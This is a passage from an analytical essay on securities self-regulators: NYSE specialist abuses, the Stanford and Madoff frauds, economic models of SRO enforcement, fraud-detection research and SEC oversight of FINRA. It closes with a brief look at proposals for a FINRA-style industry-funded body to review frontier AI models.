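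The spread data therefore support the rules that changed prices and incentives, but provide very little evidence about the reforms to the NASD's governance. Narrower spreads could make the NASD look like a better regulator even if it had not investigated anyone. The governance reforms may still have been worth making. They were meant to ensure that staff could open a case against a powerful member, so the way to judge them is by how the NASD responded to the next warning it received.

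Nasdaq remained more expensive than its main rival. *Does Market Structure Matter?* examined 320 stocks that moved from Nasdaq to the New York Stock Exchange between 1996 and 2000 and found that their average spreads fell when they moved. Some of those moves predated the new rules, but preference trading, which the rules still allowed, probably explains part of the remaining gap. In 1995 the SEC had also proposed requiring dealers to give customers' orders a chance at a price better than the displayed one, but it left that requirement out of the rules it adopted the next year.

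## What self-regulators missed after the reforms, 1998 to 2010

The SEC's 1996 order bound only the NASD. The New York Stock Exchange still policed its own trading floor under its own rules. In late 1997, federal prosecutors told the exchange that brokers on the floor had been running an illegal trading scheme for years.

### Floor brokers who shared the profits

About 500 independent brokers carried out orders on the exchange floor for other firms, usually for a commission based on the number of shares. They could see the market move before the public could, so the law barred them from trading there for their own accounts. An account counted as a broker's own if he took a share of its profits, even if it was in someone else's name.

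The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (1999) sets out the charges. Floor brokers traded through accounts in the name of a firm called Oakford and received 70% to 90% of the profits or losses. They also traded ahead of their own customers. Oakford's employees time-stamped order tickets in advance to make it look as if real orders had come in before the trades. By April 1999 prosecutors had probable cause to believe that 64 floor brokers, about one in eight, had shared in the profits of accounts they traded for.

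The exchange had known of this risk since at least January 1992, when a committee of its members reported that a broker paid according to trading profits might become, in effect, his customer's "partner" and so fall under the ban. But exchange staff checked only that brokers had billed their commissions, not how they had calculated them. The exchange also suspended its random checks of floor brokers several times, the longest from August 1995 to December 1997. Staff followed up tips and complaints during that period, but this work did not uncover the Oakford scheme.

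The 1992 report was a weaker warning than the NASD's memo of the same year, because it described what brokers might do rather than what anyone believed they were doing. Still, the exchange could tell from it where to look for misconduct. In June 1999 the SEC ordered the exchange to continuously monitor everyone who traded on the floor, examine them every two years, and thoroughly investigate signs of violations. The order covered specialists, the firms that ran the market in each stock, and some of them were already breaking the rules.

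### How specialists traded ahead of their customers

A specialist could trade with his own firm's money, but only when the market needed it. If one customer wanted to buy and another wanted to sell, he had to match the two orders and stay out of the trade.

Suppose a stock has a bid of $20.00 and an ask of $20.04, and the specialist sees one order to buy 1,000 shares and another to sell 1,000. He could match them at $20.02, and both customers would do better than the displayed prices. In interpositioning, he instead buys the seller's shares at $20.00 and sells them to the buyer at $20.04, so his firm makes $40 at the customers' expense. In trading ahead, the other form of the abuse, he sells the buyer his own firm's shares at $20.04, and the seller has to trade with somebody else at a worse price, say $20.00.

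According to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005), these practices cost customers more than $158 million between 1999 and 2003, and all seven specialist firms that traded shares on the exchange took part. At $40 per trade, losses of that size would require nearly four million trades.

The exchange had surveillance software for trading ahead, but its settings let most violations through. It produced an alert only if the customer's order had been on the screen for at least 90 seconds, a minimum the exchange later cut to 60. It also ignored trades made when the spread was below 6.25 cents, which had been the smallest possible spread before the switch to decimal prices in early 2001. The exchange did not lower this threshold until June 2002, and then only to five cents, so the trades in the example would have escaped both settings.

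Until June 2002, analysts generally reviewed each firm's alerts for one randomly chosen day a month, and they usually had to look at no more than three. The exchange's internal auditors had recommended in 1996 that the software cover a whole week, and the surveillance department had agreed, but the change took six years. In 1999 the auditors also warned that the 90-second limit made it more likely that self-interested trading would go undetected.

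Even this system produced plenty of evidence:

| Step | Number, 1999 to 2002 |
|---|---|
| Alerts from the software | Nearly 4,000 |
| Alerts referred for investigation | About 200 |
| Informal penalties | 6 warning letters and 24 fines, about $17,500 in total |
| Cases sent to the enforcement division | None |

The surveillance staff thought about three-quarters of the alerts they reviewed were probably violations, so false alarms do not explain the drop from 4,000 to 200.

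When a case did reach the investigators, they asked the firm to explain, and the firm always said it was an accident. In 2001 one firm blamed most of 28 instances on clerical error. The investigators accepted this without interviewing the specialist or his clerk. A specialist needed only two keystrokes to match customers' orders and several more to trade ahead of them, so repeated accidents were unlikely. That August, examiners from another department found that a specialist had traded ahead 94 times in one stock in one day.

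The exchange's choice of rule also kept penalties low. One of its rules against trading ahead generally required proof of intent, and violations had to go to the enforcement division. Another required no such proof and let the surveillance department impose a small fine itself. Analysts almost always cited the second rule, so investigators had little reason to ask about intent. One firm received a fine for 28 instances in 1996, a caution for 24 more in 1998 and a $1,000 fine for another 30 in 1999. In September 1999 investigators dropped a case of possible interpositioning because the customer had lost only $37 and they assumed that nobody would knowingly break the law for so little.

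The 1996 order had given NASD staff, rather than members, control over which cases to pursue. But at the New York Stock Exchange, by the SEC's account, staff set the thresholds, filtered the alerts and chose the lenient rule, so freeing staff from a committee's veto is not enough. The SEC did not say that staff went easy on the specialists because the exchange depended on those firms. By the time of the settlement, however, the exchange had barred members and listed companies from its board and made its chief regulator report to the board instead of management. These changes make most sense if a lack of independence was part of the problem.

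The exchange itself eventually discovered the scale of the abuse. In June 2002, after finding that one specialist had done a great deal of interpositioning, it began a study of three months of trading in every stock. By December it knew the practice was widespread.

In 2004 the seven firms agreed to repay the $158 million and to pay $90 million in penalties. In April 2005 the SEC censured the exchange but did not fine it, partly because the exchange had promised $20 million for an outside auditor to review its regulation of floor trading every two years through 2011. The settlement also included audio and video surveillance (SEC 2005). The same day, the SEC charged twenty former specialists with fraud. In 2009 an SEC administrative law judge found that a group of them had broken the exchange's rules but cleared them of fraud. The decision gives some support to the exchange's investigators,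 who had made little effort to establish intent but had found it hard to do.

Other exchanges had similar trouble. The Philadelphia Stock Exchange promised the SEC in September 2000 to improve its surveillance of options trading, but significant gaps remained, according to Investment Executive's *SEC issues settled cease-and-desist order against the Philadelphia Stock Exchange*. The NSX, where one member accounted for nearly half the transaction charges, did no surveillance for trading ahead until 2004. The SEC found that it had missed hundreds of thousands of such trades. An exchange can easily keep only part of a promise to improve surveillance. The New York exchange ran its software throughout these years, but the 1999 order did not specify how small or how quick a violation the software had to catch.

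### What Nasdaq's staff did not pass on

The NASD had split its regulatory arm from the Nasdaq market in 1996. The SEC (2005) examined that arrangement in a report on MarketXT, an NASD member firm that ran an electronic trading system. Over three days in March 2002, MarketXT reported thousands of sham trades, in which the same party or cooperating parties were on both sides. According to Investment Executive's *SEC rescinds MarketXT's registration*, the firm's chief technology officer generated the trades with an automated program to collect rebates that Nasdaq paid on market data.

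The SEC found that Nasdaq employees noticed the suspicious trading but did not report it to NASD Regulation, whose own automated surveillance missed it. Nasdaq also did not tell NASD Regulation that MarketXT was behind on its trading fees. Reporting this would probably have prompted an examination of the firm's capital, which was below the required level.

By 2002 the regulatory staff no longer needed a committee's permission to bring a case, but the people who saw the warning signs worked for a different subsidiary. Three days of sham trades show a drawback of the split, but they are weak evidence against it as a whole. The SEC reminded self-regulators that they remain responsible for duties they delegate to a subsidiary. The NASD and Nasdaq neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the SEC imposed no penalty.

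### Stanford and the question of what counts as a security

In 2007 the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's member regulation arm to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Within two years, two enormous Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with money from later ones, came to light at firms it supervised. FINRA's board asked four of its public members to find out what the examiners had missed. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) drew on examination files and 60 interviews with FINRA staff. Because court cases were continuing, the committee's lawyers did not interview former employees or seek information from the SEC.

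Allen Stanford owned a bank in Antigua and a brokerage firm in Houston. The brokerage sold the bank's certificates of deposit (CDs), which are normally safe deposits that pay interest for a fixed term, and collected 3% of each deposit every year. In 2003 these commissions made up 68% of its revenue. Between 2003 and 2005, the NASD received credible warnings about the CDs from at least five sources:

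| Date | Source | What the NASD did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2003 | Arbitrators who had heard a former employee's complaint | Passed it to the Dallas office, where examiners apparently never contacted him |
| September 2003 | Anonymous insider, who called it a "massive Ponzi scheme" | Decided it had no jurisdiction and sent the letter to the SEC |
| December 2004 | Fired adviser, whose claims reached the NASD through an SEC lawyer | Circulated an email in Dallas |
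| July 2005 | The SEC's Fort Worth office | Opened an examination that ended in a $10,000 fine over advertising |
| August 2005 | A letter writer in Venezuela | Put the letter in the file |

The SEC's letter explained over five pages why the bank's returns were "too good to be true". In 2002, for example, the bank reported earning about 12.4% while supposedly holding at least 40% of its money in shares. The world markets the SEC checked had fallen by almost 26% that year on average. If r is the return on the remaining 60%, then

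0.4 × (−25.9%) + 0.6 × r = 12.4%,

so r would have to be about 38%, an extraordinary return for a portfolio of bonds and similar investments.

The Dallas office nevertheless dropped the fraud question because staff doubted that the CDs were securities and so fell under the NASD's authority. The doubt was reasonable for ordinary bank deposits. American courts had held that insured CDs from American banks were not securities, and had extended this to some Mexican CDs because Mexico regulated its banks. The answer for Stanford's CDs therefore depended on how well Antigua protected depositors, but the Dallas enforcement lawyer relied on cases about American CDs that brokers had resold. A lawyer in FINRA's general counsel's office later discussed the question by telephone for about five minutes, and nobody told that lawyer that the bank was offshore or that the firm's customers had $1.5 billion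 at stake.

The staff also had two ways to act without deciding whether the CDs were securities. If customers had sold shares or bonds to buy the CDs, the law against securities fraud could have applied either way, but examiners did not check for such sales. The NASD also had a rule requiring members to follow "just and equitable principles of trade", which it had enforced in cases about insurance premiums and even a co-worker's credit card. The Dallas director thought she could use this rule only alongside some other violation, but according to Bowsher and colleagues she was wrong.

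Staff also made mistakes unrelated to the law. An examiner who had grown suspicious of the CDs misread the SEC's letter and thought the SEC had taken over the case. The enforcement lawyer believed that Ponzi schemes did not last ten years, and so took the scheme's age as evidence that it was legitimate.

In late 2007 the Dallas office asked the office in Boca Raton, Florida, to examine Stanford's Miami branch, and told it there were "no red flags". The Boca Raton director had seen Stanford's advertisements and told his team to look into the CDs whether or not they were securities. The firm refused to say what the bank owned, and the inquiry moved slowly until Bernard Madoff's arrest in December 2008 prompted the director to ask about its progress. In January 2009 examiners arrived unannounced at six branches and learned that only Stanford and one colleague knew where most of the money was.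 The SEC sued the next month. By then the scheme had grown to about $7.2 billion. A jury convicted Stanford in 2012.

The Boca Raton and Dallas offices worked for the same industry-funded regulator under the same rules, and Boca Raton had less information. Neither funding nor the limits of the law can explain why only one of them pursued the CDs.

### What Madoff showed the NASD's examiners

Madoff ran a respected market-making firm and a fake investment business on different floors of the same building. Bowsher and colleagues reported estimated investor losses of $64 billion and found no sign that the NASD or FINRA had received a tip about the fraud. The NASD examined his firm in 2003, 2005 and 2007, using one examiner each time.

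The 2007 examination took 78.5 hours. Madoff's firm told the examiner that it had no customers. It gave him statements for the bank account its genuine business used, but not for the account that held investors' money. The examiner checked the firm's capital and found an error of $7,201.68 in a total of more than $543 million. He also found late reports of bond trades, and the firm received a letter of caution.

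The NASD's own computers held contradictory information. The SEC had made Madoff register as an investment adviser in 2006, and his registration form reported 23 clients and $17 billion in assets. Under contract to the SEC, the NASD ran the database that stored these forms, but most NASD examiners had no access to it.

In September 2006 Madoff's firm also began reporting commissions, which was odd for a firm without customers. The commissions made up about 23% of its revenue, but the NASD's screening software flagged a new source of income only if it exceeded 25%. Nobody had updated the software's formulas since the mid-1990s. The examiner noticed the commissions anyway and asked about them. Someone at the firm told him they came from its London affiliate, and he did not ask for records of the trades.

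A second firm, Cohmad, shared Madoff's offices and got most of its revenue from him. It described the payments as fees for executing trades, which should have varied with the amount of trading, but in each of eight months of 2005 the payment was exactly $581,150.17. The money was really a reward for bringing in clients. Examiners asked about the payments in an interview but did not request documents. The New York office assigned firms to examiners alphabetically, so different teams handled Cohmad and Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities.

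### The public regulator missed him too

The SEC had much better information about Madoff than the NASD did. After a review of some 3.7 million emails, Kotz (2009), the SEC's inspector general, told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's investment business between 1992 and 2008. One of these complaints arrived in three versions. The 2005 version listed about thirty warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

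The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations, and never confirmed with an independent source that Madoff was trading at all. In 1992 its staff wanted records from the central depository that holds American shares, but got them from Madoff himself. In 2004 and 2005 two of its offices examined him at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. Both concentrated on whether he was trading ahead of other people's orders. The examiners accepted his answers even when they were implausible.

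One team drafted a letter asking the NASD for trading data but never sent it because it thought the data would take too long to review. Enforcement staff later asked the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a certain date, as his strategy required. They learned that he held none and took no further steps.

Outside experts repeated parts of these examinations for the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). They compared the trades on a client fund's statements for a few days in March 2005 with independent records of what Madoff's firm had traded. They concluded that this check would probably have exposed at least the fictitious trades. Some of their data came from the NASD's audit trail, which the SEC had ordered in 1996. The SEC knew about Madoff's clients but did not use the audit trail, and the NASD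 did not know he had clients.

### Was industry funding the cause?

Congress sets the SEC's budget, and the SEC has no members to please. It still missed Madoff's fraud for sixteen years, despite having far more warning than the NASD had, so a regulator can fail this badly even when the industry doesn't fund it.

The specialists are a better test than Madoff of whether funding makes a regulator lenient. Other dealers gained nothing from Madoff's fraud and had no reason to want it left alone, whereas every specialist firm took part in the violations and profited, as most dealers had on Nasdaq. The SEC's staff failed to find out what Madoff was doing, but the exchange's staff repeatedly found violations by specialists, treated them as minor offenses and did little about them. The exchange's failure fits a conflict of interest much better, although these cases include no public agency policing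 the same specialists for comparison.

Both the law and the NASD's own bylaws limited its remit. Congress had not authorized it to enforce the law on investment advisers, and it could not subpoena outsiders such as Stanford's bank. Its bylaws restricted most of its jurisdiction to individuals at member firms, while the New York Stock Exchange's older rules also covered affiliated companies. Bowsher and colleagues found no reported case in which FINRA had tried to inspect a member's affiliates. Members may prefer a regulator that interprets its powers narrowly, but the committee did not give this as the reason.

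The committee recommended that Congress let FINRA regulate investment advisers, and suggested that with this authority FINRA might have caught Madoff when he registered in 2006. This is doubtful, because the SEC already had that authority and its investment adviser unit did not examine him after he registered. Both regulators also relied too much on firms' own documents, and wider jurisdiction would not have changed that.

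The effect of personal connections is harder to judge. Madoff had chaired Nasdaq, his brother had been vice chair of the NASD's board, and his niece served on a FINRA advisory committee. The man who ran the NASD's Dallas office until 2003 became Stanford's head of compliance in 2006, while that office was still examining the firm. Bowsher and colleagues found no evidence of favoritism in either case, and Kotz found no improper tie that had influenced the SEC's work on Madoff.

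Prominence can protect a firm from scrutiny even when no one means to favor it. When an examiner asked how Stanford's brokerage kept covering its losses, its finance chief pointed out that Stanford was on the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans. The examiner never asked for Stanford's personal accounts. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had already examined him.

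## What research shows about self-regulators and detection, 2005 to 2026

In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) used a theoretical model to study how often an SRO would investigate fraud if its only aim were its members' welfare. They concluded that it would investigate less than customers would want, and that the threat of government enforcement would make it investigate more.

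### A model of an SRO that serves its members

In the model, a customer gives money to an agent, such as a broker, to invest. The investment does well or badly, and only the agent sees which. An agent whose investment did well can report a bad result and keep the difference. The SRO can investigate to find out the truth, but this costs money. It decides in advance what share of reported bad results to investigate and how heavily to punish a lie.

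Customers can rely on those punishments to keep agents honest, or offer a success fee large enough that agents earn more by being honest. The less the SRO investigates, the larger the fee has to be. Members therefore gain from weak enforcement, until high fees drive away too many customers.

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, put numbers on the model so that they could test it in a laboratory. In their baseline version, an investment returns 200 a quarter of the time and 20 otherwise, so a lying agent can pocket 180. An agent caught lying keeps nothing. Agents dislike risk, which the model represents by valuing money at its square root. If p is the share of bad results that someone investigates, the smallest fee f that keeps an agent honest satisfies

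√f = (1 − p)√180, so f = 180(1 − p)².

Each SRO investigation costs 10, which customers pay. Customers also differ in what they could earn elsewhere, so more of them invest as the fee falls. With no government involved, three investigation rates give these results:

| Bad results investigated | Success fee | Customers who invest | Members' payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
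| 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

The two payoff columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. An SRO working for its members chooses 32%, although customers would do better at 67%.

The SRO investigates more when a government agency that works for customers can also investigate. The agency's investigations cost four times as much as the SRO's, and it sets its own rate after seeing the SRO's. If the SRO stays at 32%, the agency's best response is to investigate another 32%. The fee then falls, customers have to pay for the agency's expensive investigations, and the members' payoff drops from 17 to 10. If the SRO goes up to 67%, the agency has no reason to add anything, and members get 11. The SRO therefore chooses 67%, and the agency does not investigate.

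The members' gain from keeping the government out is small here, 11 against 10. In two of Van Koten and Ortmann's eight versions, the SRO does better by staying at the lower rate and leaving the rest to the government. This is probably because their game allowed only three rates. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, where the rate can take any value, the SRO raises it just enough to keep the government out.

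In the laboratory, participants playing the SRO and the government behaved much as the model predicts. This is modest support for the model, because participants could look up their payoffs in a table, which few regulators can do.

### What the result depends on

The threat works only if the government, acting alone, would investigate more than the SRO would alone. An agency with a tiny budget or little interest in the market poses no threat. The agency's investigations must also cost more than the SRO's, or there would be little reason to have an SRO.

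The result also depends on the limit on penalties. Agents in the model start with no money, so a fine can take only what they gained. If the SRO could impose ruinous fines, a few investigations might deter everyone, and a low investigation rate would no longer force customers to pay high fees.

The model also assumes that the SRO maximizes its members' combined welfare. Many stock exchanges have since become companies owned by outside shareholders. Reiffen and Robe (2008), in *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges*, found that a shareholder-owned exchange often has a stronger incentive to enforce its rules than one run for its members. This suggests that the problem in the model arises because the regulator serves its members, rather than because it is private.

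The model also leaves out part of what went wrong at the NASD. The SRO in the model may investigate too rarely, but it always punishes the lies it finds. Núñez's theoretical work, by contrast, concluded that SROs have reasons to cover up violations they detect. Customers in the model also can't punish an agent by taking their business elsewhere later. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) added that possibility and found that an SRO's investigations can displace the penalties a bad reputation would bring, which can leave customers worse off.

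In the 2005 model, no agent cheats, because customers always pay a fee high enough to prevent it. Weak enforcement harms customers by raising that fee. A lax SRO and a strict one would therefore both report no fraud, and an observer could tell them apart only by the fees.

### When the government cannot see the real rate

The result also requires the government to see how often the SRO really investigates. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) studies an SRO that can announce one rate of investigation and apply a lower one. The government can no longer trust the announcement, so the SRO gains nothing by investigating enough to keep the government out, and it leaves all the investigating to the government.

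With the baseline numbers, members and customers both do worse when the SRO and the government agency choose their investigation rates without seeing each other's. The SRO then investigates nothing and the agency investigates 67%. The members' payoff is 8 and the customers' is 6, compared with 11 and 13 when the agency can see the SRO's rate. Van Koten's laboratory tests supported the prediction.

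The second version is closer to the history of securities regulation, since the SEC did not learn all of the NASD's criteria for dismissing complaints about broken quotes until after it began an inspection. Van Koten's remedy is fairly light. The government should check that the SRO does what it has announced and penalize it if it doesn't, but wouldn't need to repeat the SRO's investigations.

The NASD's cases over broken quotes rose sharply in 1995, after it learned that the SEC was concerned, which is consistent with the idea that a self-regulator responds to a threat. But by then the SEC was already investigating the NASD itself, which put much more pressure on it than the possible extra inspections in the model would.

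### Who exposes corporate fraud

In the model, every bad result reaches the SRO, which only has to decide whether to investigate. Real regulators often depend on someone to raise the alarm. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) examines who does this.

They began with 2,171 class actions that shareholders had filed against companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed dismissed suits, settlements under $3 million and other cases likely to have little merit. That left 216. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify whoever first brought the problem to light, which was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. In 64 cases it was the company's own managers or directors. The other 152 break down as follows:

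| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by settlements and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| News media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and government agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Customers, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 11.2% | 7.6% |

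The SEC and auditors, whose job includes protecting investors from false accounts, together exposed about one fraud case in six, roughly the same share as employees alone. Dyck and colleagues attribute this partly to access, since employees can come across a fraud at work while an outsider has to look for it. Journalists mattered most in the biggest cases, where a story could build a reporter's reputation.

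The "industry regulators" in the table were mainly bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration. Stock exchanges exposed none of the 152 frauds. This is limited evidence against self-regulation, because the frauds were mostly false statements by listed companies, while the SROs' main job was to police brokers and dealers. The study did not measure how well they did that job.

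Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. Under a federal law, people who report fraud against the government receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, which matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds, or 41%, compared with 14% of the frauds in other industries. The gap is statistically significant, but seven cases are too few to estimate its size precisely.

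The figures on auditors are more relevant to SROs, because companies pay their auditors much as member firms pay an SRO. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost that client within about a year. When another outsider exposed the fraud, about 15% of auditors lost the client.

Auditors exposed 6% of the frauds that ended before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 and 24% of those that ended later. The act gave independent directors the power to hire and fire auditors, and the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had just shown that missing a fraud could ruin an auditor. Companies continued to pay their auditors. This suggests that a watchdog can improve without a change in who pays it, although so much changed at once that nobody can say which reform was responsible. The later figure is also based on only 38 cases, of which auditors exposed 9.

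The sample has two weaknesses. The companies settled, so no court established that they intended to deceive anyone. Some employees may also have secretly tipped off journalists, in which case the employees' true share is higher than 17%.

### How much fraud nobody finds

A study of exposed frauds can't show how many stayed hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales returned to that problem in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), using Arthur Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment.

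The audit firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001. When its client Enron, an energy company, was found to have published false accounts, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old books carefully, and journalists and short sellers looked for similar fraud among them and at other companies. Nobody had expected this scrutiny, so companies could not have adjusted their earlier behavior for it.

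Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Suppose 10% of the companies in each group were committing fraud, and the extra attention exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. If investigators found fraud at only 3.3% of the other companies, the normal chance of detection would be about one in three.

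The economists tried four measures of misconduct:

| Measure | Cases | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped expose | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections to accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in class actions | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting and auditing enforcement releases | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33% (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). It combines the first two measures, which cover the kind of misconduct new auditors were most likely to uncover. From this they estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (interval: 7% to 14%).

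The method assumes Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. Because this seems doubtful given Andersen's reputation, the economists checked eight indicators of fraud from 1998 to 2000, and none showed Andersen's clients doing worse. In 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, the two groups again had similar rates of exposed misconduct. Andersen had more clients among utilities and fewer among banks, but leaving out particular industries changed the results little.

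The other assumption, that the extra attention exposed all the fraud among Andersen's former clients, is almost certainly too strong. If it exposed only 80%, the normal detection rate would be 0.8 × 33%, or about 26%. Any fraud missed despite the extra attention means that more fraud normally stays hidden than the headline figure implies.

The 33% detection rate is for public companies that deceived their investors, whether auditors, the SEC or anyone else caught them, and not for misconduct by brokers under FINRA. It does show that missing most violations is common even where no SRO is in charge, so an SRO's misses alone are weak evidence that self-regulation is the cause.

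### What a count of cases leaves out

The number of violations a regulator catches is the number committed multiplied by the chance of catching each one. One figure can't reveal both. For an SRO, the chance of catching a violation is itself the product of several steps. Consider three imaginary SROs that punish every violation they investigate:

| | Violations | Signals that reach the regulator | Signals it investigates | Cases |
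|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor surveillance | 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 90 |
| A reluctant committee | 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 90 |
| Mostly honest members | 100 | 100% | 90% | 90 |

All three would publish the same number in their annual reports, although the first two missed 910 violations each and the third missed 10. The trend is also ambiguous, because cases can rise when members behave worse or when the regulator starts watching more closely.

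Telling them apart requires a second source of information that does not depend on the regulator's own choices. Andersen's collapse provided one for corporate fraud. In the Nasdaq case, the SEC could compare dealers' quotes with what the same dealers did on Instinet. A second examiner can also provide this information. If the SEC examined a random sample of firms and found 100 violations, and FINRA's examiners had already caught 30 of them, FINRA's detection rate for violations of that kind would be roughly 30%. The rate could be lower, since some violations would escape both examiners.

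### Advisers who reoffend

FINRA publishes customer disputes and disciplinary events for individual brokers in its BrokerCheck database, which outsiders can use to study its members. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these records to follow every financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. The data covered 1.2 million people, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*.

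Egan and colleagues found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that the share was above 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of the advisers with records were repeat offenders. In an earlier draft, they reported that advisers with past misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, International Adviser reported. Including the half who kept their jobs, about 72% of offenders were still working in finance a year later. Those who moved tended to join less reputable firms, which had more misconduct of their own. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialize in misconduct and serve customers who don't know how to check an adviser's record. Misconduct was most common at firms serving retail customers,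 and in counties with older, less educated and high-income populations.

The study measures only recorded misconduct. Customers do not complain about bad investments they never notice, so the true share of dishonest advisers could be well above 7%. But a customer dispute does not prove that the adviser did anything wrong.

FINRA had the evidence of repeat offending in its own database and could have used past records to decide whom to watch. But it also made those records public, which allowed three academics to document the problem.

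### Records that disappear

A broker can ask arbitrators to remove an allegation from BrokerCheck, a process called expungement. This protects brokers from false accusations but can also hide true ones. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) identified 6,660 requests made between 2007 and 2016, covering about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms had reported. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits.

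Brokers who had cleared their records were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If most of the allegations had been false, which would justify the high approval rate, these brokers should have behaved about as well as anyone else. The 3.3 figure is lower than the fivefold figure for advisers with misconduct records, so arbitrators may have been removing some of the weaker allegations, although the two studies used different samples.

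The comparison does not show whether expungement itself leads to more misconduct, since brokers who ask for it may differ from those who don't. Honigsberg and Jacob addressed this by using the random assignment of arbitrators. Some arbitrators are more generous than others, so chance partly decides which brokers succeed. Brokers whose records were cleared reoffended more often than those whose requests failed, and they also had better careers. Removing the record seems to have made misconduct easier or less damaging to them.

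The data end in 2016, so the 84% figure describes the process as it worked then. Expungement also affects other research, because allegations removed from BrokerCheck are hard to count. Even if every request had succeeded, about 88% of the reported allegations would have remained. Unreported misconduct probably leaves a bigger gap in the record than expungement does.

### How the SEC checks FINRA

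FINRA is now the only national association for ordinary securities firms, and it oversaw more than 3,300 of them in 2022. It also monitors trading in American-listed shares and options, so it sees far more of the market than the NASD did during the pricing convention.

A law passed in 2010 requires GAO, Congress's audit agency, to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. The latest review, *Securities Regulation* (2024), examined the files of 21 SEC inspections of FINRA's programs, all begun in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The law lists ten subjects for GAO's review, and the inspections covered eight of them, including FINRA's funding, executive pay and handling of conflicts of interest. The SEC separately covered the other two, which were advertising by member firms and former FINRA staff who go to work for the industry.

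Besides conducting program inspections, the SEC reviews particular examinations that FINRA has carried out at member firms, follows up on serious problems, handles tips about FINRA and meets its staff regularly. That is much closer to the checking van Koten recommends than anything the SEC described doing before 1994.

In fiscal year 2023, FINRA agreed to fix more of the SEC's significant findings than the SEC's target required. The SEC also wanted to measure how quickly FINRA fixed problems above a certain level of seriousness, but couldn't because it had found none. Officials told GAO they expected such findings to be rare.

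This is evidence in FINRA's favor, but it has the same weakness as any count of cases. An absence of serious findings could mean that FINRA was doing well or that the inspections caught little. GAO checked which subjects the SEC had covered and how the SEC measured its own performance. GAO's public report omits the findings, the definitions of seriousness and the numerical targets, all of which the SEC considered sensitive.

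In its previous review, in 2021, GAO also told the SEC to set better performance measures and rank its findings by importance, and the SEC had done both by June 2022. Emily Gordy, a former senior vice president for enforcement at FINRA, said of the SEC's oversight at the time that "it seems a little loose", according to InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra*. She added that GAO had not identified weaknesses in FINRA's examinations of brokers. Her second comment carries less weight than her first, because she had been a senior official at FINRA and because GAO was reviewing the SEC and would not necessarily have found weaknesses in FINRA's examinations.

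In March 2026, GAO reported on how SEC divisions review their own staff procedures. Of the divisions GAO reviewed, only the one that inspects FINRA had evaluated its system for keeping procedures up to date.

The SEC's reviews of individual FINRA examinations come closest to measuring what FINRA misses, because a second examiner looks at the same firm. But the SEC typically starts a review after its own staff have found a problem that FINRA may have missed at the firm. A sample chosen this way would make FINRA look worse than it is, while FINRA's own case counts can make it look better. Reviewing a random sample of examinations would avoid both errors.

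## Plans for an industry-funded AI review body, 2023 to December 2026

In 2026 several plans to regulate frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, used FINRA as a template. Under these plans, AI developers would pay for a body that sets safety standards for their models and checks that the models meet them. By early December no such body was operating. The leading developers had a voluntary forum and had made a set of promises at the White House, and three of them were working on a standards body of their own.

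### From a forum to a FINRA for AI

The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, coordinates risk management among its members. In April 2026 every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. Thomas (2026) called it a "proto-SRO" (self-regulatory organization) in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. But it has no legal power over its members, joining is voluntary, and no government agency supervises it.

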